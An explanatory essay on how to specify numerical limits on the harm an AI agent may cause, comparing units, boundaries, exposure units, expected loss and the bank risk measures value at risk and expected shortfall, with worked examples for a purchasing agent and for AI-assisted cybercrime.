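# Setting a Numerical Limit on the Harm One AI System May Cause

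## What must a numerical limit on harm specify?

A harm limit is an upper bound on the harm that a system may cause, stated in a named unit, statistic and period. Regulators have set limits of this kind for aircraft and nuclear plants since at least the 1980s. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Whether a comparable limit could work for an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions as well as producing text, depends first on what the limit specifies.

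A company might use an AI agent to compare suppliers' offers, place orders and pay invoices, with a human reviewing only some of its decisions. The company's board or insurer might want a promise that the agent "may cause at most X harm", but nobody could test that promise as it stands. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a workable standard: a limit should be specific enough that several evaluators with access to the same resources would agree on whether a system has exceeded it. The promise fails this standard because two auditors would disagree over whether a leaked contract counts as harm, and whether a bad order that a tired manager approved was caused by the agent.

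A numerical limit on harm must first define risk. Safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm. The general business standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety definition where human life is at stake. A harm limit also needs the safety definition, because a severity without a probability limits very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no probability for any specific risk.

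*Defining Risk* (Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, 1984) calls the definition of risk a political act that expresses the definers' values. Those values are clearest in the choice of unit.

### Units of harm

The purchasing agent can overpay, send a supplier's bank details to a stranger, buy from a firm under sanctions, or order a cheaper bolt that later fails and injures a worker. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, treat the harm from an agent as a vector, a list with one number for each kind of harm. Their financial example has entries for dollars lost, exposed data and compliance breaches. They see no defensible way to convert customer records, dollars and breaches into a single unit, and they argue that a fixed conversion rate hides a value judgement.

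Suppose the company values one leaked record at $200. Under a limit on net dollars, an agent that leaks 5,000 records and saves $1 million on purchases has a net loss of zero, the same as an agent that did neither, even though the people whose details leaked received none of the savings.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a single unit lets a company hold different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to the same level and divide its safety budget consistently. But a single unit also leaves out detail that many people care about. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication*, notes that summary measures can be unsatisfying to people who want to consider different deaths and injuries separately, for instance because they think certain individuals deserve special protection.

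Counts of deaths and dollars miss some kinds of harm. A company can hold money in reserve to cover an overpayment until it is refunded, but no reserve can retrieve a copied database. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that irreversible harm has no counterpart to capital, the buffer that banks hold against losses, and that only prevention works against it. The counts also miss diffuse harm. If the agent passes over small suppliers from one region, the discrimination is real even though no single order carries a loss that anyone would record.

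It is better to set a separate limit for each unit that matters, and to prohibit outright any harm that it makes no sense to count. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for evaluating AI systems in use, takes roughly this approach. It has twelve categories of consequence and never converts the non-monetary ones into money to add them to financial losses. Separate limits have to be tighter than a combined one. For example, US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), then moved to 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same.

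### Where the system ends

The language model is only one part of the purchasing agent, and a harm limit that specifies only the model omits most of what determines the harm. Srivastava uses the term "configured system" for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a study of how insurers could price agents' mistakes, observe that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a live software migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk so that the probability of each outcome depends on how the system interacts with its setting, not on the model alone.

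For the purchasing agent, it is hard to decide whether the human approver belongs inside the boundary. The limit applies to residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) if the boundary includes the approver and the payment ceiling, and to inherent risk (the risk before any safeguard acts) if it excludes them. Including the approver also means that a careless approval counts against the system. Companies may struggle to draw the boundary because, as Ziosi and colleagues report, no standard method exists for listing the dependencies of a system whose parts come from several vendors.

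A limit must also specify which causal links count. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They add that this test alone would include a vast number of marginal contributions, so a limit might cover only first-order effects. Such a limit would count money that a fraudster steals by tricking the agent, but not wages that the company's former buyers lose. A limit must also specify where harm counts. US nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society, whereas an AI service can cause harm anywhere.

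### Per order, per year, per ton

An exposure unit is the quantity in the denominator of a rate, such as an hour, a task, a copy of the system or a year. Aviation uses flight-hours and the nuclear industry uses reactor-years. The choice of unit can make a technology look more or less risky, as *Science, Values, & Risk* shows using the case of US coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths in US coal mines fell per ton of coal but rose from 1.33 to 1.81 per thousand miners, according to Laird, in *Risks and Occupational Health*. Laird quotes Crouch and Wilson, who made the comparison and thought deaths per ton more appropriate from a national point of view and deaths per worker perhaps more relevant to a labour leader.

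The vendor of a purchasing agent would probably rather promise a rate per order, but the company using the agent needs a total per year. At a rate of one serious mistake per million orders, a firm that places 1,000 orders a year would average one serious mistake every thousand years, while a marketplace that places 10 million would average ten a year.

A fixed limit per step also permits more harm per task as agents take on longer tasks. Nagaraj and Lee write the probability of at least one harmful action in a task of *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the probability of a harmful action at each step. If *h* is one in a thousand, this probability is about 9.5% for a task of 100 steps and about 18% for a task of 200 steps.

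The period over which to count harm is also hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months may suit the business cycle, but note that this would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Similarly, a faulty part that the purchasing agent buys in March may fail three years later, and someone has to decide in advance which year's total the harm belongs to.

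### The loss distribution

*Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) distinguishes a full description of risk, which is a probability distribution over the possible consequences, from a risk measure, which is a numerical summary of that distribution. For harm in a single unit, the full description is a loss distribution, which lists the possible losses over a period with the probability of each. Here is an invented loss distribution for a single copy of the purchasing agent, counting all the losses it causes and subtracting nothing for the mistakes that human buyers would have made.

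| Loss in one year | Probability |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.98 |
| $5 million | 0.019 |
| $1 billion | 0.001 |

A cap in dollars could limit any of several measures drawn from this table: the expected loss (the probability-weighted average of the rows), the value at risk (the loss that the agent will not exceed with a chosen probability), the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), or the loss from the worst credible accident (the most severe one that assessors judge possible enough to plan for). An agent can satisfy a cap on one of these measures and break an equal cap on another, so a limit of "at most $2 million a year" is incomplete unless its author specifies the measure.

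### Compared with what, and how sure?

A limit may bound the agent's total harm or its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as human buyers, who also overpay and fall for fraud. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) usually starts by estimating the risk without AI from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, then estimates what AI adds. The method differs for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no earlier record to start from. Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

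Baselines can also change over time. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If each new version of the purchasing agent may add $50,000 to its predecessor's yearly losses, ten successive versions can each stay within the limit while yearly losses grow by $500,000. A fixed baseline, such as the company's record in the last year before it used any agent, prevents this.

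The probability in the limit describes how often large losses happen. Confidence, which is easily mistaken for it, describes how good the evidence for that probability is. Srivastava illustrates the difference with an invented refund agent. Testers force 25 attempts at refunds above the permitted amount, and the safeguards stop every one. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still reaches 13.7%, above the 10% that the testers had set beforehand as tolerable, so the test doesn't settle whether the failure rate is tolerable.

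With all these choices made, the promise about the purchasing agent might read: "With its present model, tools, payment ceiling and human approver, the agent has less than a 1% chance in any one year of causing losses more than $1 million above those that human buyers would cause. Its assessors state this with 95% confidence." The promise is now specific enough to be true or false, and changing any part of it would make it a different claim. Whether $1 million and 1% are acceptable is a separate question.

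| Part | New wording | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harm unit | "exposing more than 1,000 supplier records" | Overpayments of any size no longer matter |
| Boundary | "running without the payment ceiling or approver" | Safeguards can no longer help the agent to comply |
| Exposure unit | "in any one order" | A firm with 100,000 orders a year could suffer almost 1,000 such losses annually |
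| Statistic | "has an average yearly loss less than $1 million above" | An enormous loss can pass if it is rare enough |
| Baseline | "losses of more than $1 million in total" | Mistakes that human buyers would also have made now count |
| Confidence | "as their best guess" | Much thinner evidence will do |

### Numbers that resemble a harm limit

A target failure rate caps how often the agent may err. Srivastava stresses that failure is different from harm. A failure may do no harm, as when the agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100 and a clerk cancels the order before the supplier ships anything. Harm can also occur without any failure if the agent perfectly follows bad instructions. A low error rate is therefore useful evidence about harm, but it doesn't measure how many errors go uncaught or how much harm each one does.

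AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which state what a model can do, as a stand-in for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers prefer them because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, for which developers lack historical data. A harm limit, like a risk threshold, instead states a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, "The agent can open a supplier account and pay it unaided" describes a capability. The resulting harm also depends on who tries to exploit the agent and how well the company defends itself, which capability tests don't measure.

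A cap on compensation is even further from a harm limit, although it is stated in dollars and lawyers call it a limit, because it restricts the payment and leaves the loss unchanged. In the insurance contracts that Xu and colleagues model, the insurer pays nothing below a deductible and never more than a fixed maximum. With a deductible of $100,000 and a maximum of $5 million, the insurer pays $5 million of a $40 million loss, and the company or its victims bear the other $35 million. Xu and colleagues distinguish paying for losses from preventing them. In their test on 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, accurate premiums only moved the estimated losses from one party to another, while controls that responded to warning signs in an agent's actions cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

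## Can the limit be set on expected loss?

The purchasing agent's expected loss is the average of its possible yearly losses, each weighted by its probability:

(0.98 × $100,000) + (0.019 × $5 million) + (0.001 × $1 billion) = $98,000 + $95,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,193,000

The agent would meet a limit of $2 million a year on expected loss. In 98 years out of 100 it would cause only $100,000 in losses, and about 84% of the expected loss comes from an event with a probability of one in a thousand.

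### The case for an average

Expected losses add up across systems. If the company also runs a customer-service agent with an expected loss of $400,000 a year, the two agents' combined expected loss is $1.593 million a year. This holds even if a single fault could make both fail at once, so a company or regulator can divide a total allowance among several systems without knowing whether they tend to fail together.

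An average in dollars also makes it easy to decide which safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose a second human approver for large orders would halve the chance of the $1 billion loss. That would cut the expected loss by $500,000 a year, so the approver is worth hiring at $300,000 a year but not at $600,000.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) favours expected loss, which it calls expected harm, as the common measure for misuse of AI, meaning harm that people do with a model's help. The paper cites Koessler and colleagues in support, but they are less committed to this measure. They list an expected value as one form that a risk threshold can take, and observe that, at least for deaths, regulators more often set several limits, each pairing a likelihood with a severity.

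### From attacks to dollars

Anterola and colleagues want minimum limits that apply equally to all the leading AI companies, and they work out in detail what a limit on expected loss would involve for cybercrime. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack. Finally, they multiply the total by a factor *s* for how widely the company releases the model:

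AI-added harm = *s* × sum of (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI − *N* × *P* × *h* without AI)

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, then estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed. Four of the ten types illustrate the calculation.

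| Type of attack | Yearly attempts without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for login details | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
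| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. For a model of that ability, the added harm from all ten types comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can buy access.

The formula subtracts a baseline, but the worked total counts only the extra attacks, so it involves no subtraction. It therefore leaves out any help that AI gives to existing attackers. If AI also raised the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, the total would grow by $16 billion.

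The release factor *s* is 1 for a public API, a service that lets any customer's software call the model. It is 2 for a model that anyone can download and modify, and close to zero for one that never leaves the company. The next table gives the added harm per year for low, central and high estimates of what cybercrime costs without AI.

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
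|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Any customer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Company staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

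To keep the added harm under $1 billion, the damage figure in California's AI law SB 53, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). Vetting customers appears to achieve this in the table only because Anterola and colleagues assumed it would keep out nearly all low-skilled criminals. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and say it doesn't show that any existing scheme is good enough.

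They also acknowledge that the release factors and the effects of AI are their own priors, or starting guesses, and that they chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. They warn that the $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is a yearly total. Most of that total consists of small crimes that would never come near $1 billion individually, so they use the legal figure only as a rough reference point.

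The estimated loss from public access is well above $1 billion. It stays above $1 billion at the low end of the baseline range, and would still be about $18 billion if defenders used AI to cancel out all the added harm from the two least skilled tiers of attacker. But the range in the table comes from varying only the baseline, with guesses such as 20% more phishing held fixed.

The total also depends little on the evidence about the model. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because the guesses about common crimes would stay the same. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to both models and do little to distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger for extra safeguards on the simulated attack, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

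### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Anterola and colleagues want to replace their guesses with estimates from structured panels of experts. SaferAI, a research organisation whose method they build on, had already tried this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. An attacker has to get through every step, such as gaining entry and then moving through the victim's network, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step.

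To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked experts what each of these quantities would become if an AI model could solve a particular task from a hacking test. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, required 50 such estimates from each expert.

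For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the expected yearly loss.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The falls were also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline. Trimming the top of a range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same.

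Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' range was so lopsided that its average lay above its middle half.

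Murray and colleagues list many weaknesses in their models and advise against using the figures for decisions yet. The models leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards. They also use hacking tests to predict gains in different skills, such as deceiving people. Anterola and colleagues found another problem when they reused the ransomware figures. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an 8.4% chance of completing an attack, compared with 60% in the simulated network. Using 8.4% would cut the estimate of added harm from attacks on large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

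In defence of the exercise, Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers, unlike words such as "significant", let experts find exactly where they disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out SaferAI's general approach, adds that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, something in the model needs revision. This argument works well for common cybercrimes, which produce losses every year, but is much weaker for rare events.

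### Why the method gave no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, using casualties instead of dollars, but do not calculate a total. In cybercrime, analysts can use records of past attacks to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that their observed frequency is effectively zero. There is no data on how often attackers complete every stage, and the number of casualties per successful attack is hypothetical. Experts can still offer estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

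Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap. Models now score near the maximum on questions about planning an attack, but physical work and hands-on laboratory skill remain the main obstacles. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so progress at one stage has a limited effect. Raising the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, for example, would at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

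There is little evidence about the whole sequence. An experiment by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans from teams with AI and those from teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's later trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but the company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

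Anterola and colleagues also warn against relying on the physical obstacles. An attacker may have several routes through the same stage, and laboratory automation is making some of the work easier. They conclude that producing a number would require expert estimates of how much AI helps at each physical stage, and no such estimates exist yet. This makes a limit on expected loss hardest to apply to one of the gravest harms it might cover.

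### A sure loss and a remote disaster

Even with perfect estimates, two agents with the same expected loss can pose different risks. A second purchasing agent that loses exactly $1,193,000 every year would have the same expected loss as the first, so a limit on expected loss would have to permit both or neither. A company with $50 million in reserve could budget for the second agent indefinitely, but the first has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of bankrupting it.

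A defender can reply that the average is the right guide for anyone who bears many unrelated risks. A government responsible for 100,000 unrelated agents of the first kind should expect about 100 of the billion-dollar losses a year, usually between 80 and 120, so the two kinds of agent would cost it about the same. But this reply assumes that the risks are unrelated, and agents that run on the same model may share its faults.

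Some regulators deliberately treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same average toll. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, which limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people to one in 100,000 divided by *N*². An accident that kills 10 people may therefore have a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000, and one that kills 100 people at most one in 10 million. The Dutch rule thus requires the larger accident to be 100 times less likely than the smaller one, while a limit on expected deaths alone would require it to be only ten times less likely.

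Giving large losses extra weight would build this aversion into the average. If every dollar of a loss beyond the first $100 million counted ten times, the purchasing agent's score would rise from $1.193 million to about $9.3 million, while the score of the agent with the steady loss would stay the same. But someone has to choose the weights, and adding the scores of separate losses can then understate their combined damage. Two separate losses of $60 million would get no extra weight, although together they could damage a company as much as a single loss of $120 million.

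### The least-known probability

The purchasing agent's expected loss depends most on the chance of the $1 billion loss, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were three in a thousand instead of one in a thousand, and the chance of the smallest loss fell by the same amount, the expected loss would be about $3.2 million and the agent would exceed a $2 million limit. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about $293,000. A century without such a loss would be unsurprising in all three cases, with a probability of 74% at three in a thousand, 90% at one in a thousand and 99% at one in 10,000.

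Expected loss is sensitive to the probability of the disaster because the risk is. A measure that stayed the same whether that probability was 1 in 10,000 or 3 in 1,000 would leave out something important. This sensitivity makes expected loss useful for showing which uncertainty most needs research, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether the agent's expected loss is above or below $2 million.

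### When the average is unstable or infinite

The purchasing agent's loss distribution stops at $1 billion, but real losses may have no obvious maximum. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the Pareto distribution, a standard example, the chance of losing more than *x* dollars in a year is (100,000 ÷ *x*)^*α*, where $100,000 is the smallest possible loss. Large losses are more common when *α* is lower.

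| *α* | Chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | $200,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 25,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1.05 | 1 in 16,000 | $2.1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Infinite |

When *α* is 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add about $230,000 to the average. Each further tenfold range, starting with $10 million to $100 million, adds the same amount, so the sum never stops growing.

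Even when the average is finite, it is hard to estimate. Changing *α* from 1.1 to 1.05 moves the agent's average loss from well under a $2 million limit to just over it, and no realistic set of records could distinguish the two values. At 1.1, about 40% of the average comes from losses above $1 billion, which happen once in 25,000 years. A company that averaged its own records would therefore usually get too low a figure, until a year with an extreme loss pushed it far too high.

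Murray and colleagues think the damage per cyberattack probably has a heavy tail of this kind. Their models can't produce an infinite average, because they fit quantities such as damage to a curve with a lowest and a highest value. The curve's average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, so it still depends on someone's estimate of the worst case. With a lowest value of zero and a most likely value of $1 million, raising the highest value from $10 million to $100 million increases the average from $2.3 million to $17.3 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the approach probably underestimates total risk when tails are heavy, and recommends modelling the tails separately.

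Real losses are finite, since a company can't lose more than it owns and the world has only so much to destroy. Capping losses at some maximum makes the average finite too, and sometimes the choice of cap matters little. With *α* at 1, raising the cap from $1 billion to $1 trillion raises the average loss only from $1.02 million to $1.71 million. With *α* at 0.5, the same change raises it from about $20 million to over $600 million. A cap is most reliable when something enforces it, such as a payment ceiling that the agent cannot override, but then the ceiling provides most of the protection, not the limit on expected loss.

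A limit on expected loss suits the purchasing agent's losses of $100,000 and $5 million. Together they add $193,000 a year to the expected loss, and a few years of records from a few hundred similar agents would be enough to tell whether that figure was badly wrong. The $1 billion loss needs a separate limit on its probability or its size. Murray and colleagues likewise suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

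## Do tail measures from finance work better than an average?

Banks have a similar problem with their trading. Most days bring small gains or losses, but a few can ruin the firm, so banks also measure the tail of the loss distribution, meaning its most damaging outcomes. They do this with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a system will not exceed with a chosen probability, and expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst cases. Machine-learning researchers usually call ES conditional value at risk. For a yearly loss *L* and a chosen level *p*, such as 99%:

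VaR(*p*) = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ *p*

ES(*p*) = [1 ÷ (1 − *p*)] × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from *p* to 1

The purchasing agent's loss is $100,000 in 98% of years and no more than $5 million in 99.9% of years. The smallest amount that covers at least 99% of years is $5 million, so this is its 99% VaR. The integral for ES averages the worst 1% of years. In a tenth of those the agent loses $1 billion, and in the rest it loses $5 million:

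99% ES = (0.1 × $1 billion) + (0.9 × $5 million) = $104.5 million

A limit on expected shortfall (ES) has to state the formula as well as the level. Srivastava defines ES as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk (VaR). The purchasing agent loses $5 million or more in 2% of years, so this definition averages over those years instead of the worst 1% and gives only $54.75 million. The agent would therefore meet a $100 million limit that it breaks under the integral formula. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the integral because it also works for losses that come in steps.

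| Level | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | $100,000 | $43.8 million |
| 99% | $5 million | $104.5 million |
| 99.9% | $5 million | $1 billion |
| 99.95% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Both measures can distinguish the two agents that have the same expected loss. The agent that loses exactly $1,193,000 every year has a VaR and an ES of $1,193,000 at every level. A $3 million limit on either measure at the 99% level would therefore permit that agent, but it would rule out the agent with a small chance of disaster.

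Of the two measures, only ES rises with the size of the disaster. If the agent's worst loss were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, its 99% ES would rise to about $10 billion, but its 99% VaR would still be $5 million.

### Objections to value at risk

The promise about the purchasing agent is that it has a less than 1% chance of losing over $1 million more than human buyers would. This is a limit on 99% VaR, so it has the same weaknesses as VaR.

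Because VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off, a company can add risk there without changing its VaR. Suppose the company could save money by using an uninsured supplier, which would add a 0.8% chance each year of a $50 million loss. The purchasing agent's 99% VaR would stay at $5 million, while its ES would rise to about $141 million. A regulator could catch this by adding limits further out, such as requiring the chance of losing more than $100 million to be less than one in 10,000. The agent would fail that test, but however many such limits the regulator added, losses beyond the last one could still be any size.

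VaR can also penalise pooling. If two independent agents each have a 4% chance of losing $100 million in a year, each has a 95% VaR of zero, because it loses nothing in 96% of years. The chance that at least one loses money is 7.84%, so their combined 95% VaR is $100 million. ES doesn't penalise pooling here, since it is $80 million for each agent and $103.2 million for both together, less than the $160 million sum of the separate figures.

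Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made this kind of good behaviour part of a definition. They call a measure coherent if it has four properties:

- The risk of two systems together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- A system that loses at least as much as another in every outcome has at least as much risk.
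- Adding a certain loss of $1 million adds exactly $1 million to the risk.

ES has all four properties, but VaR lacks the first, which matters to anyone dividing up an allowance. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, warned that VaR does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities. If the company gave each of the two agents a VaR limit of $10 million, both could comply and their combined VaR would still be $100 million. With ES, the combined ES can't exceed the sum of the separate limits, even if one fault makes both agents fail together.

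The pooling problem is less common than the example suggests. It does not arise at high levels such as 99% when losses are jointly normal (bell-curve). Far enough into the tail, the VaR of two agents with independent losses and the Pareto tails described earlier is about 2^(1/*α*) times that of one. This is 1.4 times when *α* is 2 and more than double only when *α* is below 1. But the problem arises for losses that jump from nothing to a large amount, as an AI agent's might.

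Another objection is that VaR estimates rely on past prices. The trader Nassim Taleb and the finance professor Philippe Jorion debated this in print in 1997. Taleb compared VaR to a faulty altimeter, which is worse than none because a pilot may trust it instead of looking out of the window, and crash. Jorion replied that a rough estimate is better than none if its users understand how rough it is. In 2001 Jon Danielsson and colleagues added that banks' own reactions affect the risk. If many banks obey similar VaR limits, a fall in prices can push them all over their limits at once, and their selling makes prices fall further.

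Banks can also change the model. In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan that invested the bank's spare deposits pushed the bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the unit's reported VaR, which ended the breach. The traders, one of whom the press called the "London Whale", kept adding to their positions, which eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The bank later found that the model ran on spreadsheets with manual steps, and that a formula error had understated how much prices moved. In May it went back to the old model and revised the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

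ES would not have prevented this, because a model that understates price movements understates ES too. The case is better evidence that the people whom the limit restrains, such as an AI agent's vendor, should not control the loss model.

### Why bank regulators switched to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that VaR had encouraged banks to take risks in the tail. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) also criticised banks' reliance on recent prices. Some structured credit products, which repackage loans, had barely changed in price before the crisis, so models based on those prices gave little sign of the danger.

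The Committee proposed to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% ES, which it expected to capture a broadly similar amount of risk and give generally more stable results. For normally distributed losses the two are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. For the purchasing agent, the same switch would raise the figure from $5 million to $43.8 million. The change therefore makes a large difference mainly when rare losses are far bigger than a normal distribution would predict.

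Changing the measure would not have fixed the problem of calm data, so the Committee also required banks to estimate ES for a year of severe stress. Many of today's risk factors lack records from past crises. A bank therefore calculates stressed ES from a smaller set of factors with long histories, then scales it up:

ES for capital = stressed ES, small set × (current ES, full set ÷ current ES, small set)

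If the small set gives $40 million for the crisis year and $10 million today, and the full set gives $12 million today, the result is $48 million. For factors with too little data to model, the Committee proposed additional capital calculated from stress scenarios. It also limited the credit banks could take for diversification, because losses that seem unrelated in calm times can occur together in a crisis.

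The Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall (ES) in January 2016. US agencies proposed the same change a decade later, in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* on December 1 that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a final vote that month.

Banks may instead use a standard formula, whose risk weights the Committee also derived from an ES method. Two large banks already under the new rules (known in the industry as FRTB), BMO and UBS, chose the formula, according to Wood (2026) in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. Risk managers expect planned reforms to increase banks' use of their own models only slightly, as Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*. Many trading desks will therefore not calculate their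 capital from their own ES estimates, even though they have daily prices.

### The price of looking further into the tail

ES depends on the rarest losses, so it needs more data than VaR. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 agent-years of records, perhaps from 200 unrelated purchasing agents over five years, and estimates ES by averaging the losses in the ten worst agent-years. The result depends almost entirely on how many billion-dollar losses the records happen to include. The table assumes that the records contain close to the expected number of $5 million losses.

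| Billion-dollar losses in the records | Probability | Estimated 99% VaR | Estimated 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1 | 37% | $5 million | $104.5 million |
| 2 | 18% | $5 million | $204 million |
| 3 or more | 8% | $5 million | $303.5 million or more |

VaR is steadier only because it does not depend on the billion-dollar loss. For the same reason, it is steadier than ES when losses are heavy-tailed. In the earlier Pareto example, lowering *α* from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the 99% VaR from $6.6 million to $8 million, but raises ES from $72 million to $169 million. When *α* is 1, VaR is $10 million, while ES and the expected loss are both infinite.

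A stated ES is also harder to check against actual losses. For a 99% VaR, an auditor can count how often losses exceed the figure, which should be no more than about 1% of the time. To compare rival forecasters, auditors use a scoring rule, which penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known. A sound rule gives the lowest average penalty to a forecaster who reports the true value. Squared error does this for averages, and a different rule does it for VaR. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such rule exists for ES on its own.

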